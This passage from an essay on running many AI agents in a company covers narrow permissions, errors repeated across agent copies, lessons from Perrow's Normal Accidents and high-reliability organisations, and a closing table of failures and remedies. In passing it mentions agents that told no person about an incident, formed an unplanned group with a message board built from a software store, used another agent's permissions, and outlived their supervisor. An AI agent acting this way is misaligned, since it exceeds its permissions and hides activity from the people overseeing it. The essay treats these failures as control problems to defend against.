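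Narrow permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but also its usefulness. If password resets make up 60% of tickets, an agent that can only reset passwords leaves the other 40% to staff. The company could split the rest among several narrow agents, such as one for access and one for laptops. But then a new employee's ticket has to pass through all of them, and an agent may leave out a fact at each handoff. Before it divides the work, the company should count how many of last year's tickets would have needed more than one agent.

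### What carries over from managing people

Companies already get reliable results from fallible people, and much of the ordinary management they use carries over to AI agents. For example, banks require two people to approve large payments, hospitals use checklists when one shift hands over to the next, and most companies limit what a junior employee may spend.

Some of them also assume that different people make different mistakes, but copies of an agent tend to make the same ones. Each mistake also spreads further because there are many copies and they work quickly. An employee who misunderstands the rule on contractors' access might get five accounts wrong before a colleague notices, while 20 copies of an agent could get 5,000 wrong in an afternoon. An hourly limit on account changes therefore matters more for agents than for staff.

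Of the methods companies use to control employees, sanctions work least well on AI agents. An employee who could lose her job has a reason to ask before she exceeds her authority. Withdrawing an agent's access stops that agent from doing more damage but doesn't deter the other copies, so the company has to use software to block forbidden actions. It also can't count on agents to report one another, since none of the agents in OpenAI's July incident told a person what was happening.

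In other ways, agents are easier to manage than people. The company can give an agent the same ticket 100 times, read its memory, and send a correction to every copy at once. A bad correction will spread just as fast, so the company should try each correction on one copy first.

Larger teams take more coordination in both cases. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In its tests on building applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as the team grew. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) more usefully proposes comparing the benefit of one more agent with the cost of running and maintaining it.

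### Which failures better models would remove

Better models should reduce the failures that begin with one agent's mistake. An agent that reads charts correctly won't report 105,000 units, and one that recognises what it doesn't know may ask where a traveller lives instead of guessing. But progress will probably be uneven. Reid and colleagues (2026) note that agents struggle most with work such as legal advice and long-range planning, where no program can check the result immediately.

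The retailer's conflicting targets and the 02:00 outage involved no mistake, so better models would not necessarily prevent them. The agents might avoid such failures if they could see one another's plans, but the company has to give them that access and a rule for deciding which agent gives way.

As agents become more capable, their shared errors could become rarer but harder to spot. In one framework that Jwalapuram and colleagues examined, GPT-4o agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases and GPT-5 agents in over 90%. The GPT-5 agents were presumably also right more often, but the company would have fewer disagreements to help it find the remaining errors. Greater ability also creates new risks, since weaker agents might never have built a message board out of a software store.

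Companies also tend to give better agents longer jobs, so they can get more done while their jobs fail about as often as before. By the chain formula without corrections, six agents that are each right 95% of the time succeed in 73.5% of runs. If each agent's error rate halves and the chain doubles to twelve agents, they succeed in 73.8%.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

A more general objection is that any sufficiently complex system will fail, whatever its owner does. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water.

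Perrow blamed two properties of such systems. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where each step follows the last so quickly that there is little time to intervene. He argued that a system with both will eventually have a serious accident, and that extra safety devices can make the problem worse by adding interactions. He also saw a dilemma for managers, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

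Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with studies of organisations that ran such systems with very few serious accidents, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations trained constantly, had staff check one another's work and encouraged them to report their own mistakes. They followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could halt flight operations.

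The software company could copy some of this by letting any employee pause the agents, rehearsing shutdowns and collecting reports of near misses. The rest would be harder to copy, because these organisations relied on experienced people who had worked together for years and whose own lives were often at risk. Agents that start each job with an empty context have no such experience.

A good safety record can also be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined near misses involving US nuclear weapons and concluded that they fitted Perrow's theory better than the optimistic one. But neither theory predicts how often a help desk will fail, and most office work is much easier to slow down than a reactor. The manufacturer can hold an order for a day, and the software company can run its database jobs one after another. A company that controls every agent can loosen the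 coupling this way if it accepts the delay, so for an office system Perrow's argument is a better reason to build in slack than to expect disaster.

### What control permits for each failure

The table shows the strongest result that control over all the agents normally allows. These results are judgements about well-run systems, and prevention applies only to foreseen cases.

| Failure | Control permits | Main remedy and its limit |
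|---|---|---|
| A handoff leaves out a fact | Prevention | A required field stops the job, but an agent can still fill it in wrongly |
| One agent's error spreads | Early detection | A check against an outside record, before any step the company can't reverse |
| Agents share a model's weakness | Early detection | Outside tests, since the vendor controls the training |
| Agents copy one another's verdicts | Prevention | Blind votes, which don't correct mistakes that agents make separately |
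| A false entry becomes an accepted record | Early detection | Source labels and a reference copy that agents can't edit |
| Two agents overwrite the same lines | Prevention | Version control, which compares text and not meaning |
| Separate changes don't work together | Early detection | Tests of the merged code, which can't cover every combination |
| Agents pursue conflicting targets | Prevention | One owner for each quantity, once somebody notices the conflict |
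| Agents form an unplanned group | Limitation of damage | Isolation and a shutdown that reaches every agent, though agents may find channels nobody knew about |
| One agent uses another's permissions | Prevention | A program that limits each task to the permissions shared by everyone who handles it |
| Sub-agents outlive their supervisor | Limitation of damage | Containers and time limits, which can't undo finished work |
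| Private information reaches the wrong person | Prevention for data in known fields, otherwise limitation of damage | Placeholders and separate contexts, which work poorly for private details in ordinary prose |
| Harmless actions add up to a failure | Limitation of damage | Caps on totals, such as database load, which also delay legitimate work |
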